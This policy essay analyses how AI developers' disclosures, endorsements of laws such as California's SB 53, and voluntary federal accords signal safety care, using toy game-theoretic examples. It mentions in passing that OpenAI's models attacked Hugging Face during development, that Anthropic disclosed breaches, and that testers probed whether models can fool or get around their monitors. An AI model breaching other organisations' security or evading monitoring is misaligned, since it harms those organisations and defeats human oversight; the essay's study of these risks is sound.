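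Making companies explain themselves publicly doesn't guarantee good explanations. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, found that British companies often used standard explanations when they departed from the code. A careless developer could copy a standard explanation as easily as a statement of principles. But if a developer rejected one measure in the safety chapter and published the stricter test it ran instead, readers could tell it apart from a developer that simply wanted to do less. They can't do that when all they see is a missing signature.

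### Supporting a law that you already follow

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, argued that a transparency law would stop developers from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it added that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. *What They Are Saying*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, similarly said that SB 53 wrote voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

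An example with two developers illustrates the argument about competition. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both publish and 2 if neither does. If only one publishes, that developer gets 1, because disclosure takes time and reveals secrets, and its rival gets 4. Each is better off not publishing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. If a law makes both publish, each gets 3.

A developer in this position will sincerely support the law and still stop publishing if the law fails. Its support shows that it wants everyone to disclose, but not that it would disclose alone. That fits Anthropic's later conduct, since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

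A developer's support for a law could reveal more when the law takes away its freedom to stop reporting. A developer that expects to stay careful loses little from such a law, as in the example at the start of this section. By supporting the law, it predicts that it will stay careful, and it would lose much more if that prediction were wrong.

But SB 53 may have taken away little freedom. Anthropic acknowledged that the law would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so complying added little to its costs in 2025. The law stops it from publishing nothing, but a developer can still shorten its reports, write vaguer promises or, if it publishes a justification, weaken its framework. If withdrawing entirely would be worth 10 to a careless developer and thinning out its documents would be worth 8, the law takes away only 2. With a 60% chance of wanting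 to withdraw, the developer expects to lose 1.2, not 6. It would therefore support the law in exchange for 3 in goodwill, even if its support decided whether the law passed.

Anthropic's endorsement is modest evidence of care, though somewhat better evidence than silence, because the bill's fate was uncertain. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, and a large developer's support might have helped persuade him to sign this one. Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about tests and safeguards.

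Anthropic (2026) went considerably further in its *Advanced AI Framework* that June, proposing that governments require large developers to bring in an independent evaluator with access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticize the developer. Penalties would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and policymakers would choose from several ways to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

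Some of the proposal again matches what Anthropic already does. Under its own policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months, as the proposal would require. But its policy requires outside review only in some cases, and no agency can currently stop it from deploying a model. The proposal's provisions on outside review and deployment would place new constraints on Anthropic if Congress adopted them. Whether they count as a strong signal depends on how likely Anthropic thought adoption was.

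### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI came to support strict rules later. It formally opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. A year later, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

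The letter doesn't mention SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists no public stance for the company. Both could be right if OpenAI lobbied privately.

In the letter, OpenAI presents its request as a way to avoid duplication, which is a reasonable aim. But the EU receives developers' safety plans privately, so under the proposal a developer could have satisfied California with a report that Californians couldn't read. A company that wanted to disclose less would have welcomed this proposal, though OpenAI may not have intended that, since it was publishing system cards anyway.

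In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois. He urged other states to keep to the same core of published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warned that adding more risked "policy creep". He wrote this on July 15, 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

About five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to add more requirements. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules and endorsed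 four more California bills. Lehane said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

This may be true. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has learned something about the need for monitoring. But it also has a damaged reputation to repair. Both result from the same attack, so the timing fits either explanation.

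The content of the request is more informative than its timing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because OpenAI had already introduced them, a law would add little to its costs at first, but would stop it from dropping the monitoring once people forgot about Hugging Face. The freedom to stop spending up to a fifth more computing on a training run is probably worth much more than the freedom to stop publishing a short report, so a careless developer would be more reluctant to give it up. OpenAI's request is therefore better evidence of care than an endorsement of SB 53 in its original form would have been.

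### Raising rivals' costs

A developer may also support a costly rule because the rule would hurt its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by making smaller developers pay for staff, technology and review committees. He added that the protections might be needed anyway, and that both things could be true. (A company that sells control systems might also benefit from a law that requires them.)

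The moat may not keep out the companies Kimura has in mind, because SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane wrote in September that federal safety rules should also cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not startups. A rule with these exemptions mostly burdens OpenAI's large rivals, especially any that haven't built similar monitoring. It could also discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold.

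Anthropic's June proposal would reach more competitors than SB 53 does. It would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if their revenue is below $500 million. A company might support this broader coverage to burden its rivals or because it worried about what they were building.

*A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains why a company might go beyond the current rules to bring about stricter ones. The company knows how much a cleaner technology costs, but the regulator doesn't. By adopting the technology voluntarily, the company shows that a strict rule would be affordable. The regulator then imposes that rule on everyone, including competitors that find it harder to comply.

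An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI monitoring. A regulator thinks compulsory monitoring would be worth 6 to the public. Monitoring is either cheap, costing a leading developer 1 and its rival 3, or expensive, costing them 4 and 6. The regulator considers the two cases equally likely, so it expects a total cost of 7 and doesn't impose the rule.

If the rule passes, the leader takes business worth 3 from its struggling rival. When monitoring is cheap, adopting it early costs the leader 1 and the rule then earns it 2 (3 in business minus 1 for continued monitoring), for a net gain of 1. When monitoring is expensive, adopting it early costs 4 and the rule costs the leader another 1, so it would lose 5 and doesn't adopt early. The regulator can therefore infer from early adoption that monitoring is cheap, and it imposes a rule that costs the industry 4 and benefits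 the public by 6.

The leader in this example doesn't care about safety at all. Its early adoption gives the regulator accurate information about the cost of the rule, but not about whether the leader is careful. A regulator could reasonably act on OpenAI's experience with monitoring, or Anthropic's with outside reviewers, without judging how careful either company is.

The regulator can draw the wrong conclusion if the leader has too much to gain. If the leader would gain 9 in business from the rule instead of 3, early adoption would be profitable even when monitoring is expensive, because the leader would spend 8 in total (4 before the rule and 4 after it). A regulator that still took early adoption as proof of low costs would then impose a rule costing 10 for a benefit of 6. The regulator should trust early adoption less as evidence when the leader expects to take a lot of its rivals'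 business.

### Telling the motives apart

If the regulator permanently rejects the stricter rule, a company trying to burden its rivals, as in Denicolò's account, has no reason to keep doing more than the law requires, but a careful company still does. If California rejects OpenAI's amendments and OpenAI keeps monitoring its training runs for years, a desire to burden rivals becomes a poor explanation. This test takes time, and it can't distinguish care from a wish to avoid another expensive incident.

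Readers can also look for proposals that would embarrass the company making them. Lehane's September post proposes requiring developers to notify any organization whose security their model breaches during development or evaluation, if the model also gains access to protected systems or confidential information. That requirement would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The list of reportable incidents in Anthropic's June proposal closely resembles California's and would probably not have covered the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July. OpenAI has proposed the stricter rule on this subject, but it did so after its attack was public, while Anthropic wrote its list before either company had disclosed a breach.

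A company that supports a rule to raise its rivals' costs has no interest in helping them comply cheaply. Anthropic's proposal includes public or pooled funding for independent evaluators, which could make outside reviews cheaper for everyone. Giving away monitoring software would be stronger evidence that a developer isn't trying to burden its rivals, since it would give up something immediately and reduce any advantage it expected from the law. A careful company might still keep such software private if publishing it would help attackers.

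### The voluntary federal schemes of 2026

Joining the federal schemes is still voluntary for developers. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on pre-release review does not authorize mandatory licensing. The review can last up to 30 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A longer review is a greater burden on a company with something to hide, so it would be informative to know which developers asked for 14, but BGR Group doesn't name them.

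The framework that grew out of the order is even harder to learn from. Major developers met officials at the White House on August 4 and agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell exactly which models it covers, what a participant must do or whether a developer has honored it. Nolan's sources say that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside it, so a developer of such models may be absent without having refused to join.

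Joining may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models that looked government-approved. If customers or officials punish companies that stay out, careless developers will join too. Most of the leading companies were already joining federal testing. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

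The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is at least public. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, committing their companies to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

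*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the accord. Meta had refused the EU Code partly because of legal uncertainty, and an accord with no legal force avoids that problem. Meta's two decisions are consistent, but they are also what one would expect from a company that prefers unenforceable promises.

When nearly all developers sign, signing is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that half of 100 developers are careful, and that 48 careful ones and 42 careless ones sign. A developer that signs then has a 53% chance (48 in 90) of being careful, only slightly above the 50% for all developers. One that doesn't sign has only a 20% chance (2 in 10), so refusing is stronger evidence about a developer than signing.

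This holds only if developers stay out for reasons connected with care. If eight more developers of each type stay out because of legal advice or a scheduling problem, a developer that stays out has a 38% chance (10 in 26) of being careful. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but didn't sign, according to Stan. Both had signed the whole EU Code, which supports binding duties, so it would be rash to conclude that they care less about safety than xAI does.

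How members carry out the accord could still help readers tell them apart. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a December 3 meeting with the signatories, the White House said each would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have its board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the board under the accord. A developer could hire a demanding auditor and publish the full report, or hire an undemanding one and announce only that the audit took place.

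## How mandates change testing and the wording of reports

If a law makes a developer publish every test result, the developer can avoid publishing a bad one by never running the test. It can also describe a result in words so general that readers learn very little.

### When it pays not to know

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studies a seller that doesn't know how good its product is but can test it. Suppose Birch knows only that its new model is equally likely to be safe or faulty. Customers would pay 4 for a model they knew to be safe, nothing for one they knew to be faulty, and 2 if they couldn't tell. A test that shows which it is costs Birch 0.5, and customers can't see whether Birch has run it.

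Suppose first that the law requires Birch to publish the result of any test it runs but doesn't require it to run one. If Birch publishes nothing, customers can conclude that it hasn't tested, so they pay 2. If Birch tests, it gets 4 half the time and nothing half the time, which averages 1.5 after the cost of the test, so it does better by not testing.

Without the law, Birch could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. If customers still paid 2 for a model with no published result, testing in secret would earn Birch 2.5 on average (half of 4 plus half of 2, minus 0.5), so it would test. Customers should expect that and treat silence as a sign of a fault. Birch then earns nothing if it stays silent and 1.5 on average if it tests, so it still tests.

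| Rule | Does Birch test? | What customers learn | Birch's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Yes | Whether the model is safe | 1.5 |
| Must publish any result | No | Nothing | 2 |
| Must test and publish | Yes | Whether the model is safe | 1.5 |

The publication law hurts customers because it gives Birch an innocent explanation for its silence. This assumes that Birch obeys the law, that nobody can fake a result, and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence, which many players in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game failed to do. The example also assumes that Birch's only use for the result is to show it to customers, but a developer that wants to repair faults has another reason to test.

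In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model companies that can acquire information about the risks of their products. A mandate is better for consumers given the information companies already have, but companies acquire more of it when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news. Either rule can therefore be better for society if companies aren't liable for harm, or are liable only when negligent. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm however careful it was, the two rules are equivalent. They may still differ for AI catastrophes, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

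Suppose half of 100 developers have a seriously faulty model. Forty of the 100 would test their models if they could hide the results, but only 16 would if they had to publish them. Without a disclosure law, developers find 20 faults and hide them all, while with the law they find 8 and publish them all. If developers repair every fault they publish, fewer faults remain without the law only if developers repair more than 8 of the 20 they hide.

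### Would AI developers stop looking?

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking too closely at how they govern the models they use internally, in case they find something unfavorable. They credit the point to METR and don't cite a developer that skipped a review for this reason, so the incentive is plausible but undocumented.

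The 2023 federal order resembled the law in the example, because at first it covered only red-team tests that developers had chosen to run. But the reports were confidential, so a bad result would have harmed developers less than a public one. California's incident rule has a similar weakness, because the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

Developers have their own reasons to run many tests. A company will usually want to learn that its model gives wrong answers or leaks customers' data before customers do. The incentive not to test is probably stronger for questions with less commercial value, such as whether staff follow safety procedures or whether a model used internally can get around monitoring.

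Some companies have accepted scrutiny even of their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. They also cite a METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. Fear of bad findings evidently didn't stop these four from giving METR access, but they volunteered, so we can infer little from them about developers that didn't.

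### Requiring the test as well as the report

Lawmakers can require testing as well as disclosure. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires testing for models with systemic risk and calls for state-of-the-art methods.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so they decide which tests to run and how thorough to make them. They probably couldn't lawfully skip assessment altogether. New York and Illinois take much the same approach, though Illinois will add compliance audits in 2028.

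Lawmakers who require testing also have to deal with weak tests. Suppose again that half of all models are faulty. A thorough test catches 90% of the faulty ones, a light test catches 20%, and neither fails a safe one. A model that passes the thorough test has a 91% chance of being safe (50 in 55), while one that passes the light test has a 56% chance (50 in 90). If readers can't tell the tests apart, a developer that cares only about passing will choose the light one.

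The EU's "state-of-the-art" standard addresses this if the AI Office knows the field well enough to apply it. Readers could also judge developers' effort if developers described it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers explain how they tried to defeat their own safeguards, including whether they tried to make a model fool its monitors.

Another remedy is to let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential, which Charnock and colleagues think could make developers less averse to scrutiny. This protects the incentive to look for problems, but the public learns less. Confidentiality makes the most sense where an official receives the findings and can act on them.

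### More words and fewer specifics

When a developer has something to report, its lawyers have good reason to prefer general wording. A sentence such as "our safeguards may not prevent all misuse" is nearly impossible to prove false and gives rivals and plaintiffs nothing to use. Copying a similar sentence that another company has already published without trouble is even safer. Text that would be equally true of many companies is called boilerplate.

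American companies' annual reports show how this can develop over time. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that between 1996 and 2013 the reports became longer, more repetitive and harder to read, with more boilerplate and fewer specifics. Companies also reused more of their own wording from one year to the next. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics, and found that new regulatory and accounting requirements explained most of the added length. Fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors accounted for nearly all of it.

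The risk-factor section of corporate filings became compulsory in 2005. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Measures of risk and company value also reflected this information, which suggests that investors used it.

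Both findings can be true. If a company writes six pages about lawsuits when its competitors write one, the length gives investors information even if every sentence is standard. The length of passages in AI reports could also be informative, though less so. Investors can compare thousands of companies, and market prices combine the judgments of many professional readers. Someone comparing a dozen AI developers can't easily tell whether a long passage on cyberattacks reflects greater danger, greater care or more cautious legal advice.

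### What developers wrote about their training data

Training data summaries offer the best chance to compare mandatory disclosures by AI developers, because many developers had to answer the same questions at about the same time. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. These summaries are more relevant to copyright and privacy than to catastrophic risk.

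Developers' disclosures are vague partly because the legislature loosened the requirements. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's drafts. After industry groups objected, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges for the number of data points.

OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines Lab describe the copyright status of their data in such general terms that they could swap sentences without making any of them false. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain". According to Shen and colleagues, Google's statement, which covers products from Search to YouTube, is similarly brief and adds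 that Google uses copyrighted material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". The programmer Simon Willison quotes a document in which Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, refers to public-domain content and "content that may be subject to intellectual property protection".

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that make it look more specific, but under the one for purpose, the company writes that its datasets further its mission to unite emotional intelligence and IQ. Shen and colleagues found the most detail in Anthropic's document, including some on how the company acquires and processes data, but not enough for people to protect their copyright or personal information.

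A training-data document can add little to what a company already says. When Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model, it announced that it had trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's separate training-data document.

More copying is likely. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that many developers seemed to be waiting for the leading companies to publish their first statements, and would probably base their own on them. Shen and colleagues point to another cause, which is that fuller disclosure can expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits that may well cost more than the penalty for saying too little.

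### The same company on a stricter form

The EU's template for training-data summaries calls for much more detail. OpenAI has made disclosures under both laws, which allows a comparison. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long.

| Subject | OpenAI's California statement | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video |
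| Public datasets | No names | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages |
| Web crawling | Not described | The crawler's name, its behavior and the period covered |
| Data made by AI | OpenAI uses it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 produced some of it |
| Licensed data | Data accessed through partners | Neither "yes" nor "no", but "other" |
| Websites crawled | Not described | Kinds of site, but no names |

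The form led OpenAI to disclose facts it had omitted from its California statement. It also makes odd answers easier to notice. For example, OpenAI dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be a simple explanation, such as that someone else had archived the pages, but readers at least have a specific question to ask.

The form worked less well where OpenAI had more to protect. A footnote in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes a required list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content crawled. OpenAI instead wrote that its main sources include academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It could defend this by citing the main text of the notice, which calls only for a narrative summary. Soon after the notice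 was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the rule's scope was unclear and that this could encourage companies to disclose less.

A form can also produce boilerplate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has almost the same wording as the one for Astra, which is dated five weeks later. Apart from the model's name, the main differences are the dates and the list of models that generated synthetic data. The two models may have had similar training data, but a reader of the first document would learn little from the second. The size ranges don't help much either, because OpenAI ticked the top box for every type of data and other leading developers may well do the same.

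Other developers have filled in the template with very different amounts of care. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. The document for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored 93% for transparency, while a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%. Microsoft answered one question about its data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

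Microsoft hadn't labeled its file as the required summary, so its low score may be partly unfair. One person scored each document and another checked the result, and they could judge completeness much more easily than accuracy. Still, four of the five scored above 80%, which suggests that a conscientious developer can fill in the form properly. The group behind the study has since found 80 summaries and still reports vague and incomplete answers, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

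### Redacting and leaving out

Developers can also withhold details openly, since California lets them redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, among other reasons. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that the term covers almost any information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because it is secret. This can include a testing method, knowledge of what doesn't work, or the fact that a developer has achieved some capability.

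Hattingh wrote about draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. He imagined a developer with an efficient new safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Other redactions might not protect real trade secrets, but the bills included no process for challenging them.

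Hattingh proposed barring trade-secret redactions of information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and letting the state challenge doubtful redactions. SB 53 as enacted does neither. He also warns that generous redaction rules now could make stricter ones harder to pass later, because courts have sometimes treated forced disclosure as an unconstitutional taking of property when a company had good reason to expect secrecy.

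Redaction may be a smaller problem than vague writing, because a redaction leaves a visible gap that the developer has to explain. A developer that instead writes "we conducted a range of evaluations" hides just as much without having to justify anything. Making redaction harder without setting a minimum level of detail could therefore push developers toward vaguer text.

xAI chose to fight AB 2013 in court, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. The statements its competitors posted under the law suggest that a developer can publish something without giving much away, though a court might still decide that the law requires more than they wrote.

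### Reports due on launch day

Most public disclosure duties take effect when a model is released. California's launch-day deadline prevents reporting delays like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it means companies prepare the report in the weeks when they are under the most commercial pressure. If the report is the last thing holding up a launch, managers will want it finished, and safety staff may have to write it when they would be more useful testing the model.

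OpenAI dated its EU training-data summary for Astra the day before the model reached the European market. It could reuse nearly all the text of its GPT-5.5 summary, which came about three months after that model's launch. Reusing text may do little harm in a description of training data, but copying last year's assessment of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would be much worse.

Tying reports to launches also leaves gaps in what is reported between launches. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may use models to run evaluations or do research unconnected to any particular release, and that a system card may never mention this. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months without launching it, and a heavy reporting duty at launch gives it a small extra reason to wait.

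California and New York partly fill the gap with regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a separate public report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of internal models changes significantly. Their top priorities include how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, and how much of the work on training new models a human expert reviews. A fixed date is easier to enforce than a trigger such as "significant change", which depends on the developer noticing and admitting the change.

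When developers report on a regular schedule, people may start using a new model before the next report is due. The previous report is still useful if the new model is only slightly more capable and the developer's safeguards have some margin to spare. When capabilities jump, readers need the assessment before launch, so a quarterly report works better alongside a short launch report than in place of one.

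### Which losses can be recovered

These effects matter because mandated reports can make up for the lost signal only if they are fairly accurate guides to a developer's care. Skipping a test does more damage than redacting a passage or wording it vaguely. A redacted passage still exists in the developer's files, and an official with the power to demand documents may be able to obtain the facts behind a vague paragraph. If the developer never ran the test, no result exists, and by the time someone asks for one, the model may have been in use for months.

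The evidence that mandates make reports vaguer is stronger than the evidence that they discourage testing, which would be the more serious loss. Companies have used general language to meet a legal duty in both annual reports and AB 2013 statements, while the claim that developers will forgo tests rests on theoretical models and a warning. This difference is partly unavoidable, since anyone can read a vague report but outsiders rarely learn that a developer decided not to run a test.

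OpenAI's two accounts of its training data suggest that specific questions draw out some of the detail that developers leave out of a summary. For safety reports, a form could include questions about which tests the developer ran, how long testers spent and what scores the model received. But if the form covers only tests the developer chose to run, Birch has the same reason not to test as it does under the law in the example. The form would also need to list some tests that every covered developer must run, and regulators would have to keep that list current as models change.

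## How enforcement changes the credibility of disclosure

A form with specific questions helps readers only if developers answer truthfully, and a careless developer may lie if it expects to get away with it. Strict enforcement makes the answers more believable, but it also makes the act of filing less informative, because careless developers then file too.

Suppose a law requires 100 developers, 50 careful and 50 careless, to state whether their safeguards failed seriously in the past year. Ten careful developers and 30 careless ones had such a failure. Careful developers answer truthfully, and careless ones claim a clean record unless somebody would catch them lying. If nobody enforces the law, 45 careful developers and 20 careless ones file. Within each type, failures are as common among developers that file as among those that don't. A regulator could punish developers that don't file,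 and it could also check the answers.

| | No enforcement | Filing enforced, answers unchecked | Filing and truth enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that file | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a developer that files is careful | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a developer claiming a clean record is careful | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| False claims of a clean record | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Failures disclosed, out of 40 | 9 | 10 | 40 |

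Without enforcement, readers can learn from who files, since a developer that doesn't file has only a 14% chance (5 in 35) of being careful. With full enforcement, they lose that clue but find out about every failure. If the regulator enforces only filing, readers lose the clue and gain almost nothing, because 30 of the 90 claims of a clean record are false.

A government can easily end up in this last position. Anyone can see that a developer hasn't published a framework on its website, but showing that a published framework contains a false statement usually requires access to the developer's records.

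### Silence under New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring software shows what can happen when even filing is hard to enforce. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to get an annual independent audit for race and gender bias and post the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

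The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers have considerable discretion over whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit could mean that an employer used no such tool, had decided the law didn't apply, or was ignoring it. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance". As in Dye's model, readers could not treat silence as bad news when it could have an innocent explanation.

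Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. This meets a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favored group's. Employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law didn't cover them, so the posted audits were a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The study describes the law's early months, and compliance may have changed since. The state AI laws also leave developers less discretion, because computing power and revenue determine who is covered. But outsiders often can't check either figure, so a developer's silence could still be hard to interpret.

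### When honesty pays

A developer that cares only about its own payoff will tell the truth if it expects to lose more from a lie than it gains. Let *G* be its gain from lying, *p* the chance that somebody proves the lie, and *L* everything it loses if that happens. Honesty pays if

*pL* > *G*.

If a lie is worth 5 and has a 20% chance of discovery, the total penalty must be more than 25 to deter it. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the penalty needed.

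SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* warns that this may be trivial next to the revenues of the companies the law covers. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. That figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a full year, so actual annual revenue may differ.

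The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion. The maximum for OpenAI would probably be smaller, because a fast-growing company's turnover in the previous year is lower than its current annualized revenue.

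| Chance that someone proves the lie | Largest gain deterred by one maximum California fine | Largest gain deterred by a $1.2 billion EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $60 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

Suppose a false safety statement lets a company with $40 billion in annual revenue launch a model one week early, and the model brings in 5% of that revenue. The lie is worth about $38 million. One California fine couldn't deter it even if discovery were certain, but the largest EU fine would deter it if the chance of discovery were above about 3%.

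California could fine a developer for more than one violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the penalty depends on how serious the offense is. If each false statement counted as a separate violation, a developer certain to be caught would have to make at least 38 before the fines matched its gain.

### The rest of the penalty

The fine is only part of *L*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost public goodwill as a separate risk for developers that break the law. A developer caught lying may also lose staff, face lawsuits and attract more official scrutiny. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

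In the example, if the chance of discovery is 10%, the total penalty must be more than $380 million. Nearly all of that has to come from something other than the California fine. The $380 million is about 1% of the company's annual revenue, so losing a few large customers could be enough, but customers will leave only if they care about the lie.

A developer with a reputation for care also has more to lose than one that readers already distrust. This helps make its statements credible, much as schooling is informative in Spence's model because it is harder for less productive workers. But a mandate is meant to add reports from reluctant developers, and their reports most need outside checks because concern for reputation restrains these developers least.

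Employees can make discovery more likely. Suppose each person who knows about a lie has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 14%. If 20 know, it is 64%, and the total penalty needed in the example falls from $380 million to about $60 million. A developer that wants to lie therefore has a reason to let few people see the results. (In practice the chances aren't independent, since one resignation can encourage others and one dismissal can frighten them.)

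According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who deal with critical safety incidents. They might not cover an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a false statement in a safety report. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says that courts can award only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court could perhaps order the company to stop retaliating, but the employee wouldn't receive damages under the statute for a lost career, so someone with valuable company shares may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

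### A promise that binds until it changes

Before SB 53, a developer that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its framework, and SB 53 also bans misleading statements about the developer's compliance. A developer that skips a promised test and then claims to have followed its framework could therefore violate both rules.

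If Birch gives outside testers two weeks instead of the six that its framework promises, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The state has to prove only that Birch didn't follow its framework, not that two weeks was unsafe.

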